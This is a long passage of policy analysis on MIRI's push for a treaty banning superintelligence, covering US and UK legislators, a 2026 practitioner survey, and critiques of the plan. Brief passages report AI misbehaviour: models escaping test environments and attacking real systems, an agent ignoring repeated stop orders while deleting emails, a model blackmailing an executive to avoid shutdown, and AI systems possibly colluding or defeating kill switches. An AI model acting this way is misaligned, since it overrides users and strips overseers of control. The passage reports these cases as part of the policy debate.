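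Bateman accepted that a danger to everyone gives all countries a reason to cooperate, unlike climate change, from which Russia might gain a little. But Soares's answer has a serious gap, because governments have to believe in the danger first, and those with the most to lose from a freeze will be the hardest to convince. Leaders who think they can control what they build have the same motive to cheat as in any other arms race, and the other side would have to catch them.

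In Bateman's experience, negotiations over cyber norms very often got stuck on monitoring and enforcement. Soares said that states would need a way to ensure that new chips were not being used to advance toward smarter-than-human AI, and MIRI's draft agreement sets out a chip register and inspections for this purpose. The comparison with cyber weapons is too pessimistic about large training runs. A government can hide malicious code on a laptop, but training a leading model takes a great many chips and, by Soares's estimate, as much electricity as a small city. The comparison works better for research, because a method for training AI more cheaply is as easy to hide as code, and MIRI would have to rely largely on interviews and whistleblowers to find it. Verification would probably catch a project that looked like those of 2025, but would become less reliable as training got cheaper.

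Bateman also asked who would gain from a freeze, because it would leave the United States in first place, China a little behind, and everyone else at the bottom, so most countries would want something in return. Soares answered that these countries would give up only the race to superintelligence. They could still develop self-driving cars, useful chatbots and narrow medical AI, and the United States could let them use its chips remotely.

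His examples were all civilian, and he did not discuss AI for intelligence analysis, cyber operations or weapons. Under the draft agreement, armed forces could keep the models they already had, but the limits on training would keep them from getting much more powerful general-purpose ones. The leading country would keep its current advantage but lose the chance to extend it. MIRI accepts that loss because it thinks a country that wins the race will die with everyone else, but a defence official who doubts this does not have that reason to accept it.

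Soares and Yudkowsky argue that states should be prepared to destroy a rogue data centre if nothing else works. Bateman asked Soares what would happen if the country that built it had nuclear weapons, as North Korea, India and Pakistan do. Soares said good diplomacy should make a strike unnecessary. He wanted governments to rely first on each country's own interest in survival, then on the treaty's monitoring and enforcement, and then on non-violent sabotage, such as Stuxnet, the computer virus that damaged Iran's nuclear programme. He said military action should be the last resort, and that states should announce well in advance that they regard superintelligence as a threat to their lives. He considered superintelligence worse than nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors.

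Bateman pointed out that this answer relies on the hope that a nuclear-armed government would recognise that a strike on a data centre was limited, and not the start of an attempt to overthrow it. He also noted that Stuxnet only delayed Iran's programme, and that Israel and the United States later bombed the country. His example shows that sabotage can postpone a decision about military force without removing the need for one.

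Some security writers would keep the threat of sabotage but drop the treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the AI company Scale AI. Under their system, a state that tried to gain dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, at first by cyberattack and in extreme cases by striking its data centres. States would continue to compete in AI while keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists. The proposal also has organised support in Washington. Varun Krovi, director of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, described the paper as "a call to action" in the fund's *New proposal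 to prevent catastrophic escalation*.

Deterrence avoids two of Bateman's objections, because it doesn't require trusting China to keep a promise or stopping AI development in the United States. It also requires less agreement about the danger, since a government that has never worried about extinction may still fear a rival's dominance. His other two objections remain. A state cannot sabotage a project it hasn't found, and an attack on a data centre could start a war whether or not a treaty permits it. MIRI's draft agreement relies on similar methods, but it sets written limits so that each government knows what would provoke an attack. Soares gave Bateman another reason to doubt any plan that lets development continue. He said that human intelligence seems to have crossed a threshold that other primates did not, and that nobody knows whether AI has similar thresholds or how close they are.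 States that deter one another from seeking dominance might still cross such a threshold by accident.

Soares's answers on cheating, the military lead and war all depend on how likely the catastrophe is. Jakub Kraus, a journalist who used to work at the Center for AI Policy, focused on that likelihood in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), a review for the law and national security publication Lawfare. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are far too sure of their conclusion, and he mentions the treaty only briefly.

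Kraus doubts that MIRI has shown alignment to be as hard as it claims. MIRI compares AI training to natural selection, which shaped humans to survive and reproduce but left them craving junk food. Kraus objects that evolution had no engineer to supervise it, pause it, run tests and make changes. He is also unconvinced by MIRI's argument that any AI able to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust. He thinks a near-future system might be clever enough to help with the research and still safe enough to use.

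Kraus is also not convinced that a misaligned superintelligence would win. In his view, companies could protect their models better against theft, biological laboratories could tighten their security, and cheaper AI systems could monitor the more powerful ones for signs of malice. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that such systems might conspire with one another against people, but Kraus thinks the monitoring systems might not need to be perfectly aligned to prevent this.

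Kraus also expects the world to change before superintelligence arrives. In the book's fictional takeover, the AI's makers do no real safety testing, there is no meaningful regulation, and nobody suspects the AI when a plague breaks out. He finds this implausible because job losses, scams and attacks involving AI would have alarmed people long before then. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity is bad at responding to shocks. They also argue that safety methods tested on weaker systems could fail on the first one able to kill everyone. Kraus says that argument assumes a sudden jump in ability that may never come.

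Soares's argument does not require certainty. He told Bateman that if a bridge had a 25% chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it and build a better one. Kraus accepts much of this, writing that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. So the case for stopping holds despite doubts like Kraus's, but those doubts affect how much a country should be willing to risk to make others stop.

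A simplified calculation shows why this matters most for military force. Suppose an illegal project would kill everyone with probability *p*. Bombing it would certainly stop it but would start a nuclear war with probability *w*, and that war would kill half of humanity. If governments count only expected deaths, they should bomb when *w*/2 is less than *p*. For someone as confident as MIRI, with *p* at 0.95, bombing is the better choice even if war is certain. With *p* at 0.01, it is better only if the chance of war is below 2%. Two officials who agree about the risk of escalation could therefore disagree about bombing because they have different estimates of *p*.

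### The 2026 survey of security practitioners

The largest body of evidence on what security professionals think comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 people to more than 70 questions. Of these, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' experience there. They included retired generals, former under secretaries and former senior directors at the National Security Council.

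The researchers sent 350 invitations through their professional networks and on the suggestion of participants, and paid $150 for a completed survey. They warn that this method probably favoured people who already thought AI was important. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey, and Shanahan co-wrote the foreword. These results bear most closely on MIRI's case:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
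| How likely is it that AI will operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| How likely is an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents put it at 10% or more |
| How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction within 50 years? | A majority put it below 1% |
| Should the United States put speed or safety first in AI development? | 38% balanced, 32% leaned toward safety, 29% toward speed |
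| Which kind of AI should developers prioritise? | 10% chose systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous |
| Should the United States pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons? | 61% yes, 10% no, 17% uncertain |

Most respondents took loss of control seriously but thought extinction very unlikely. The question was about a loss of control that people could not reverse, so many respondents must have expected humanity to survive one. MIRI holds that nobody would survive losing control of a superintelligence, a claim Kraus had already questioned. Most respondents thought extinction very unlikely even though the group's median forecast was that AI would reach human level in 2032 and go well beyond it by 2038. Twenty respondents thought AI would never go well beyond human level.

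The published results include no question about a treaty on superintelligence or a national ban. A majority of respondents wanted agreements on AI weapons, but a country could agree to limit autonomous drones and continue trying to build superintelligence, much as Seth Moulton's Geneva-style convention would have allowed. Many of those who chose "other" on the arms control question supported agreements in principle but doubted that states could design or enforce them. Respondents also rated how well various measures would reduce catastrophic risk. International coordination came last, with 44% rating it effective, and respondents had more confidence in testing AI models and in technical safeguards.

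The survey's most publicised figure is based on the 56 of 111 respondents who gave usable answers to both relevant questions. In the foreword, Shanahan and Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology, wrote that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. That majority was 61% of the 56, or about 34 people, nine of whom had put the risk and their limit in the same range. The institute also reported in its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years, but 33% was the median probability respondents gave.

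Shanahan's own recommendation had little in common with MIRI's. In their foreword, he and Reiner noted that practitioners could not agree on whether they would see a loss of control coming. They wanted government and industry to build the capacity to test AI systems independently, instead of spending more on the race for capability. Shanahan had said in 2025 that the book's global proposals deserved serious consideration, but the foreword, written a year later, does not discuss a halt or a treaty. Even testing would have meant a change of emphasis at the Pentagon. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote its January 2026 strategy, which states that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment".

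The survey closed on 15 July 2026, just before several companies and the British government's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI models had broken out of their test environments and acted against real computer systems. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, said she was sure the incidents would have influenced the answers. The incidents were also an early test of Kraus's prediction that visible trouble would bring a response. Advocacy groups asked for a federal investigation, a House subcommittee requested a briefing from OpenAI, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), an August opinion article in the Oman Observer by a veteran of counterterrorism and cyberdefence, compared the incidents to the warnings that officials missed before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

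The incidents did not turn the discussion of the survey toward a ban. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) collected highlights from the launch event in early September. One speaker, Hamza Chaudhry, who leads national security work at the Future of Life Institute, was asked what policymakers should do. He recommended better cyber defences for small utilities, wider use of existing executive powers, and detailed talks with China about biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and military uses of AI. He did not suggest putting a prohibition of superintelligence on the agenda.

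## Members of Congress after the book, September 2025 to August 2026

In the year after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, two members of Congress publicly associated themselves with MIRI's campaign. Brad Sherman, a Democratic representative from California, recommended the book at a hearing. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, released a video of Yudkowsky and Soares briefing him and later cited the nuclear treaties as a model for AI. Other members, including Republicans, publicly expressed concern about AI escaping human control, but the laws they proposed mostly concerned American companies.

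### MIRI's account of its briefings

In an appeal for donations published in late 2025, MIRI (2025) wrote that Bourgon, Soares and the researchers of the Technical Governance Team did most of its briefing of policymakers and security professionals. It also wrote that "various" members of Congress had told it the book had "a valuable impact on their thinking", and that conversations with policymakers felt more productive than a year earlier. When it released its treaty sketch in September, MIRI had also written that members of both houses were asking it for legislative proposals. It did not name the members in either text.

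MIRI was trying to raise $6 million when it wrote the appeal, so it had a reason to describe its meetings favorably, though it added that nobody could yet tell how much of this interest would lead to action. A request for proposals is better evidence than praise, since it suggests that an office wants material it can use. But congressional staff had also asked Orpheus for a draft bill in 2023, and few of those offices planned to take up the issue.

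MIRI was not yet well placed to answer such requests. Its draft agreement was written for governments to sign, but members of Congress need bills that direct and fund the work of American agencies. In the appeal, MIRI said its governance work was only beginning to move from broad questions to specifics, and that it wanted "shovel-ready packages" for politicians. It still had to work out which laws Congress could pass first to monitor chips, and what legislation would require tamper-proof ways of checking how owners use them. The team was also hiring people who knew government. Around the same time, MIRI announced in its newsletter that it had recruited Brian Abeyta, a former Pakistan director at the National Security Council.

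Few members have confirmed any of this in public, which fits Bourgon's earlier remark that serving officials often praised the book in private and then declined to comment. Most members had said little about advanced AI. In January 2026 a user of the online forum LessWrong had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, research the public statements of every member of Congress. LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), a podcast of posts from the forum, reported that some members of both parties were aware of AGI, but that awareness wasn't widespread and both parties were preoccupied with China. Claude found no substantial statement about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. An automated search will miss some public remarks and can't detect private conversations, so the members MIRI has in mind could easily be among the 151.

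ControlAI was also briefing members of Congress and their staff. It reports giving more than 100 briefings since mid-2025 and says it used them to explain the need for a global prohibition of superintelligence. It has also helped constituents send more than 195,000 messages to their representatives. MIRI's appeal gives no comparable figure for its own meetings. A member who endorsed a worldwide ban in 2026 might well have heard the idea from ControlAI, or from both groups.

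### Brad Sherman and the book

Sherman held up *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a congressional hearing in January 2026. According to one viewer's rough transcript, he complained that AI companies were not really focused on the issue the book raises, recommended it, and added that "the title tells it all". The title states the book's warning but does not mention the treaty.

The episode pleased MIRI's supporters, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), an anniversary review, mentioned it in the opening paragraph beside praise from Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. Props are common in Congress, however. Senator James Inhofe brought a snowball to the Senate floor in 2015 to cast doubt on global warming, and it was not regarded as a contribution to climate science.

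Sherman was concerned about AI long before the book, though MIRI can fairly claim to have given him something to point to. He spoke about the promise and peril of AI to graduates of the University of California, Los Angeles in 2005 and returned to the subject there in June 2026, according to his office's *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later* (2026). In a 2007 speech, he called engineered intelligence more explosive than even the spread of nuclear weapons. He cited experts who had told the House Science Committee to expect a computer more intelligent than people in roughly 25 years, or by about 2032. He also predicted that intelligent computers would help build still more intelligent ones, and doubted that a malevolent machine could be kept "in a box", because somebody would let it out for a good stock tip. People who had worked on AI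 risk for years were surprised to discover this speech in 2026, and some of them blamed their own early decision to stay out of politics.

Sherman went further in late February, when he announced legislation. He objected that the country was spending trillions on stronger AI and "almost nothing" on keeping it under control. His full announcement refers to the book, so the bill is one of the few legislative proposals of the period with a documented link to MIRI. In its March newsletter, MIRI welcomed the bill as a sign that policymakers were beginning to recognise catastrophic risks, but noted that it was domestic and repeated that international coordination was necessary.

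Sherman next proposed ways to address the danger. In June, Sherman (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion without legal force, to a bill more than 1,000 pages long. Congress would state that the government should work with the leading AI companies on research to control the ability of AI systems to develop "self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication", or to set their own goals. His second amendment to the bill would widen a definition to include, among other things, AI with signs of self-awareness or ambition and AI that might cause "widespread loss of human oversight or control" of essential government functions. Filing an amendment is a small step, because the Rules Committee decides which ones the House may vote on.

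Both amendments directly address loss of control, which few texts considered by Congress had done. Sherman wanted the government to help the companies find a way to control such systems, whereas MIRI doubts that anyone will find one in time and wants the companies to stop. Self-awareness also matters less to MIRI than to Sherman. MIRI argues that a system is dangerous if it pursues the wrong goals with enough skill, whether or not it is self-aware. A test for self-awareness could therefore miss a system that MIRI considers dangerous.

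### Bernie Sanders and the nuclear precedent

Yudkowsky, Soares and other researchers briefed Senator Sanders in early 2026. Sanders released a nine-minute video of the meeting, and a two-minute excerpt spread widely on Twitter. Because he published the video himself, this is the best-documented briefing MIRI has given to any member of Congress. We can't tell from the video how much Yudkowsky and Soares influenced Sanders, because other researchers briefed him at the same meeting.

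At a press conference on 25 March, he announced his first bill after the meeting, the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which would halt the construction of new data centres for AI. Companies could still train larger models in existing centres or build new ones abroad. MIRI's draft agreement takes nearly the opposite approach, letting data centres operate under inspection while limiting what their owners may train. ControlAI declines to support moratoriums on data centres because, it says, they don't address the risk of extinction.

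A month later Sanders took up the international side. On the evening of 29 April he held a public forum at the Capitol, *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*. (MIRI's newsletter dates it to 30 April, which it already was in Beijing, where two of the speakers joined by video at seven in the morning.) The livestreamed discussion lasted about 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). The four speakers were:

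- Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who also leads the Future of Life Institute;
- David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who initiated the 2023 statement in which the heads of the main AI companies called extinction from AI a global priority;
- Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance;
- Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chairs the Chinese government's expert committee on AI governance.

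None of them worked for MIRI. If an organization outside Sanders's office was behind the forum, it was more likely the Future of Life Institute than MIRI.

Sanders opened with harms such as lost jobs, lonely teenagers and the end of privacy. He then turned to a possibility he found more frightening, that AI might become smarter than people and escape their control. In the published transcript, *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*, he said one might have expected AI development to pause and countries to regulate AI "through an international treaty like we did with nuclear weapons", but neither had happened. He concluded that the world needed cooperation and dialogue.

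This puts Sanders among the supporters of an international agreement, but his word "regulate" could mean either limits on AI development or a ban on superintelligence. The nuclear treaties of the Cold War allowed some states to keep their weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five nuclear powers and protected the civilian use of nuclear energy by other countries. A similar AI treaty could let the United States and China continue to build more powerful systems within agreed limits. MIRI borrows inspections and declarations from the nuclear agreements, but it wants no country to possess a superintelligence.

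He also told the audience "unequivocally that there has been no serious discussion about this existential threat" in the Senate. Taken literally, this is too strong. Schumer's December 2023 forum, where Bourgon spoke, had been about doomsday scenarios, and Sanders himself had just quoted a warning that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had given in the Senate a few days earlier. The claim is more defensible if he meant that senators had not debated whether to act, since the 2023 forum took place behind closed doors and led to no vote on the question.

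The panel backed up the experts Sanders had quoted. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%. Tegmark thought it was probably much higher than 20% if companies continued without regulation, and Krueger put it above 50% if nobody did anything. Sanders had invited people who agreed with him, so their estimates are weak evidence of opinion in the field, but Krueger also cited surveys in which most AI experts gave extinction or something equally bad a chance of at least 10%.

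Krueger explained how people might lose control in much the same way as MIRI. He stressed that an agent with the wrong goal would resist being shut down, since it could not pursue the goal afterwards. He gave a small example from Meta, where a researcher asked an AI agent to tidy an inbox and it began deleting all the emails. It carried on even after she told it several times to stop. Tegmark described an experiment in which a model learned that an executive planned to shut it down. It found evidence of his affair in the company's email and threatened to expose him.

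The Chinese speakers' remarks matter because American sceptics of a treaty usually assume that China would refuse one or cheat. Zeng, who had joined the call to stop superintelligence, said there was no practical scientific way to keep it safe. Citing the limits that Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing had found in mathematics, he doubted that anyone could ever prove an AI completely safe, and he hoped for as much safety as people could achieve. Xue, who was more measured, said that international efforts so far were fragmented and "not very effective". He blamed uncertainty about the risks, governments moving more slowly than the technology, and rivalry between the major AI powers. Both men advise the Chinese government, but neither spoke for it, so their presence at the forum is weak evidence about what Beijing would sign.

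Their participation caused most of the controversy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", and argued that the real danger was letting another country set the global standard. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also objected. According to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), Sanders answered that if President Trump could sit down with President Xi, scientists from the two countries could too. Trump was about to meet Xi in Beijing, and Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* cites a report that both governments were considering AI for the agenda. Sanders said he was surprised and delighted by the news.

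Few politicians joined Sanders. Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* describes an audience of mostly congressional staff and progressive activists, and calls him the only prominent politician then asking for serious international cooperation against the danger. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) also presents him as breaking with both parties. Tegmark saw a wider movement, which he called a "Bernie to Bannon coalition". Bannon has called AI one of the most dangerous technologies in human history and signed the Statement on Superintelligence, but he holds no office, so he cannot vote for a treaty.

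### What MIRI asked for in *The Hill*

In the spring or early summer of 2026, MIRI made its own request to Washington in an op-ed in *The Hill*, a newspaper that covers Congress. The op-ed called on the American government to lead in coordinating a global halt on frontier AI development, according to MIRI's newsletter announcing the piece. "Frontier" AI means the most capable current models, so this is a larger request than a ban on superintelligence. A senator can support a ban on superintelligence and hope that the technology is many years away, but a halt on frontier development would stop the next model from OpenAI or Google and start costing companies money immediately.

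The op-ed also gave the United States the leading role, while Sanders emphasized two rivals talking as equals. American leadership might appeal to an official like Bessent, who wanted his own country to set the standard, but it wouldn't satisfy anyone who wanted America to stay ahead by building faster.

The same newsletter encouraged readers to ask their representatives to voice support for an international halt. MIRI thought the timing was good because Anthropic had written in June that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. An option to pause is much closer to the off-switch MIRI had suggested for hesitant governments in 2024 than to a halt, and a member of Congress could endorse Anthropic's statement without wanting development to stop.

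### Bills on loss of control

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the most detailed bill of the period, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, on 29 September 2025. MIRI's book had gone on sale less than two weeks earlier, but it probably had little influence on the bill, since the two senators had already proposed a licensing body for AI in 2023.

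Their bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part before releasing such a system, and one that released it anyway would pay at least $1 million a day. Officials would test for a "loss-of-control scenario", which includes an AI pursuing goals its designers did not intend or undermining attempts to shut it down. The bill defines artificial superintelligence more loosely than MIRI does, to include some systems that only match people across most tasks. Within a year the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The plan would include options for preventing or managing superintelligence, which could extend to nationalisation. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee.

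Hawley and Blumenthal's bill reflected more of MIRI's premises than any earlier bill, as their mention of nationalisation suggests. But they set their threshold a hundred times higher than the 10²⁴ operations at which MIRI would forbid training. A company could spend roughly $100 million on a model before the senators' programme applied, based on the price MIRI assumes for a run at its own cap. The bill also restricts release, while MIRI worries about what a system might do as soon as it exists. The bill has no international provisions, so an official who concluded under it that superintelligence was close and too dangerous to build would have no instructions for dealing with a Chinese laboratory.

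In July 2026, AI models attacked real computer systems during tests, which made the distinction between building a model and releasing it matter in practice. The incidents also led some members of Congress to propose an AI kill switch. Platformer's *Congress proposes an AI kill switch* connects the proposal to OpenAI's cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, published an article arguing for a kill switch and for mandatory standards on the development of frontier models. The article describes the incidents as "warning shots" and lists threats to government databases, bank accounts and personal identities.

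Those are sensible reasons to want a way to shut down the AI models of 2026. But Krueger had explained at Sanders's forum why a kill switch might fail against a much more capable model, which would foresee the attempt and have a motive to prevent it. A kill switch, which stops a system that already exists, is also easy to confuse with MIRI's off-switch, which is meant to stop companies from building the system.

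### Republican worries and the August letters

Like Hawley, the Republican Eli Crane of Arizona had grown uneasy. At a House subcommittee's roundtable on 16 April, he asked whether the AI race amounted to people engineering their own destruction, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article republished by Rep. Min's office. He was questioning a race that most of his colleagues at the House China committee's hearing the previous June had wanted to win. Other members at the roundtable had more immediate concerns. William Timmons, a Republican from South Carolina, asked about pornographic images made from people's likenesses, and the Democrat James Walkinshaw worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI system might keep American forces from taking lethal action because it had classified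 the action as immoral. This is also a fear of machines disobeying people, but McGuire would presumably respond by making weapons more obedient.

Crane's remark counts as a public mention on the scale of uptake. Neither he nor Hawley asked for an agreement with China. Doing so was probably riskier politically for Republicans than for Sanders, since Bessent had attacked even a conversation among scientists. The Republican bills that Responsible Statecraft mentions, from Hawley and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, would restrict the use of AI in fields such as medicine and banking, but not the development of more powerful systems.

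In August, Sanders wrote to the companies, citing the rogue models and the news that researchers had used AI to develop new viruses, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). He accused the companies of racing ahead with a technology "that nobody can fully understand, predict or control". In the letter, which his office published, he also reminded them of their own promises. Anthropic had committed in 2023 to pause whenever its models outgrew its safety procedures. Meta had said in 2025 that it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce, and OpenAI had made a similar pledge.

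The promises are useful in argument, but each lets the company decide whether the condition has been met, and they bind only the firms that made them. A voluntary pause by American companies would face the same objection MIRI raises to a national ban, that the nearest Chinese competitor might catch up within months. By the time of the letter, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had sought to address this problem by calling on the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Pacing is a weaker aim than a halt, but the employees were asking for an international approach, which most of the bills in Congress lacked.

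On 10 August Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, urged Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, to schedule open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. His letter (Rep. Casar's office, 2026) cited the same hacking incidents and called advanced models "a clear risk to the safety and security of the American people", but did not mention a ban. On 3 September he and Sanders announced legislation for one in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, with a clause directing the United States to seek international agreements.

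## The UK Parliament, 2025 to 2026

The House of Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligence in January 2026. By September, more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister to ban superintelligence in Britain and seek an international agreement against it. ControlAI ran the campaign behind this, and MIRI had little documented involvement.

The peers who opened the two Lords debates in January both thanked ControlAI for its help, and nobody in either debate mentioned MIRI or its book. Andrea (2026) reported ControlAI's results and named MIRI only because Bourgon had testified in the Canadian Parliament. ControlAI's published advice to campaigners mentions Yudkowsky for an essay he wrote on why explanations fail.

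MIRI's arguments may have reached Westminster indirectly. Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, told the Lords that developers grow AI systems instead of building them, as Bourgon had told American senators. But she probably got this description from ControlAI, which uses it in briefings and credits it to *The Compendium*, a 2024 text by Connor Leahy and others.

### ControlAI's briefings

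ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started in the autumn of 2024. Its staff wrote to members without an introduction, wrote again to those who did not answer, and asked the people they met to suggest colleagues. Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser there, held more than 150 meetings between September 2024 and February 2026. She reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she gave 140 introductory briefings, all but 14 of them to parliamentarians in person. MPs accounted for 42%, peers for 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures for 22%. She therefore reached the offices of about 59 of the 650 MPs.

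García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, estimated that 80 to 85% of parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. MPs typically have three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have no staff. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones!" A parliamentarian assured her that if a company's AI posed unacceptable risks, its board would stop the project.

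She found it more effective to open these conversations with the names of experts than with her own arguments. If she began by saying that AI might cause human extinction, she had to prove it at once, and she thought she lacked the standing to do so. So she first showed parliamentarians the 2023 statement on extinction that Krueger had initiated, signed by famous scientists and company heads, and then explained how developers train AI and why they cannot reliably control it. When someone suspected the executives of advertising their own products, she answered that independent scientists had signed too, and that some employees had risked millions of dollars in shares to speak out.

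It also helped that she brought press articles, which parliamentarians often asked to keep, and a YouGov poll for ControlAI in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. She compared AI with bridges and medicines, which engineers and drug companies must test before the public uses them. She could also quote Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, who had said in early 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic".

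Experts' warnings are good evidence that the danger deserves attention, but weaker evidence for any particular remedy. The executives who signed the 2023 statement went on building more powerful models. A parliamentarian who trusts their warning could conclude that Britain needs a ban or better safety tests.

ControlAI asked those it briefed to support a statement that left this question open. Supporters repeat the 2023 warning that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". They welcome specialised AI for its benefits to growth, innovation and public services, but add that "superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security". They say that Britain can secure the benefits and reduce the risks by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

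Labour made the promise in its 2024 election manifesto. The statement therefore asks for national regulation, not a ban or a treaty. A supporter might be content with compulsory testing, which is much less than MIRI wants. But the statement was harder to sign than its last sentence suggests. Several MPs and staff members who saw it early on predicted that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction".

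By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI had met had signed, and Andrea later put the share at about half. García Martínez says the first ten supporters were the hardest to find. Once there were 40 or 50, members began introducing their colleagues, and each new name took less effort. The campaign passed 100 supporters in December 2025. Members who agree to a 45-minute meeting on AI risk are probably more open to the argument than those who ignore the invitation, so the share who signed doesn't measure opinion in Parliament as a whole.

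ControlAI raised prohibition more directly as members became familiar with the problem. This may help explain why it had a better reception than Green-Lowe reported in Washington, where talk of a ban tended to end the meeting. García Martínez also advises campaigners to decide which parts of a policy are essential and concede the rest. MIRI was much warier of concessions in its 2024 communications plan, although both it and ControlAI chose to talk openly about extinction.

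### The House of Lords debates

Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened the first debate on 8 January 2026. His formal question was about keeping advanced AI "safe and controllable", after the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, had warned of autonomous systems that might evade human oversight. In his speech, he also asked the government to recognise superintelligence publicly as an extinction threat, to prevent its development on British soil, and to "champion an international agreement" to prohibit it (Hansard transcript, republished by Parallel Parliament, 2026). These requests closely match MIRI's call for a treaty, though he had prepared the speech with ControlAI.

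Baroness Cass, an independent peer, agreed with almost everything he said but feared the world had less time than the five years he had allowed. Lord Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister, wanted superintelligence prohibited until somebody knew how to control it. He pointed out that advanced AI depends on a scarce supply of chips and chipmaking machines, which governments could monitor, and asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms.

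Baroness Kidron worried instead that Britain was becoming dependent on American companies whose systems it could neither inspect nor abandon. Baroness Bennett of the Green Party doubted that language models would ever reach human-level intelligence, and was more concerned about power cuts and bad data. Viscount Camrose, speaking for the Conservatives, said national rules alone could not work because the hardware, data and skills behind AI are spread across the world. He wanted an agreed definition of artificial general intelligence first. Peers had information from a House of Lords Library briefing as well as from ControlAI.

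Lord Leong, answering for the government, did not respond to Fairfax's requests for a ban and for an international prohibition. He said that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, and that the government was backing research on keeping AI controllable with up to £15 million. He said most AI should be regulated "at the point of use", meaning that the health regulator oversees medical AI, for example, and the financial regulator oversees AI in banks. When the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones asked whether this left the developers of general-purpose AI unregulated, Leong replied that the government was still working out at which level to regulate.

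The second debate, on 29 January, dealt with the international question directly. Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked what plans the government had "to bring forward proposals for an international moratorium on the development of superintelligent AI". In his speech he also discussed safeguards that would let development proceed safely, which is a less strict position than a moratorium. He noted that states had agreed to reduce nuclear weapons in the 1980s and to ban chemical weapons in the 1990s, and argued that no country would gain by losing control of its own military systems. He also cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said at Davos that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. Hassabis's offer does not commit his company to anything until the others agree, but it is some evidence that competition is part of why the companies continue development.

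Of the ten members who spoke before the minister, three besides Hunt clearly backed a moratorium. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, called a moratorium and binding regulation "our only hope", but admitted that states would find them hard to agree on and harder to enforce. The Bishop of Hereford wanted an international moratorium until machines could have something like wisdom and love, with a safe means of shutting them down. Foster came closest to MIRI's position, asking for "verifiable commitments from all major AI-developing nations" and for Britain to lead efforts to prohibit superintelligence.

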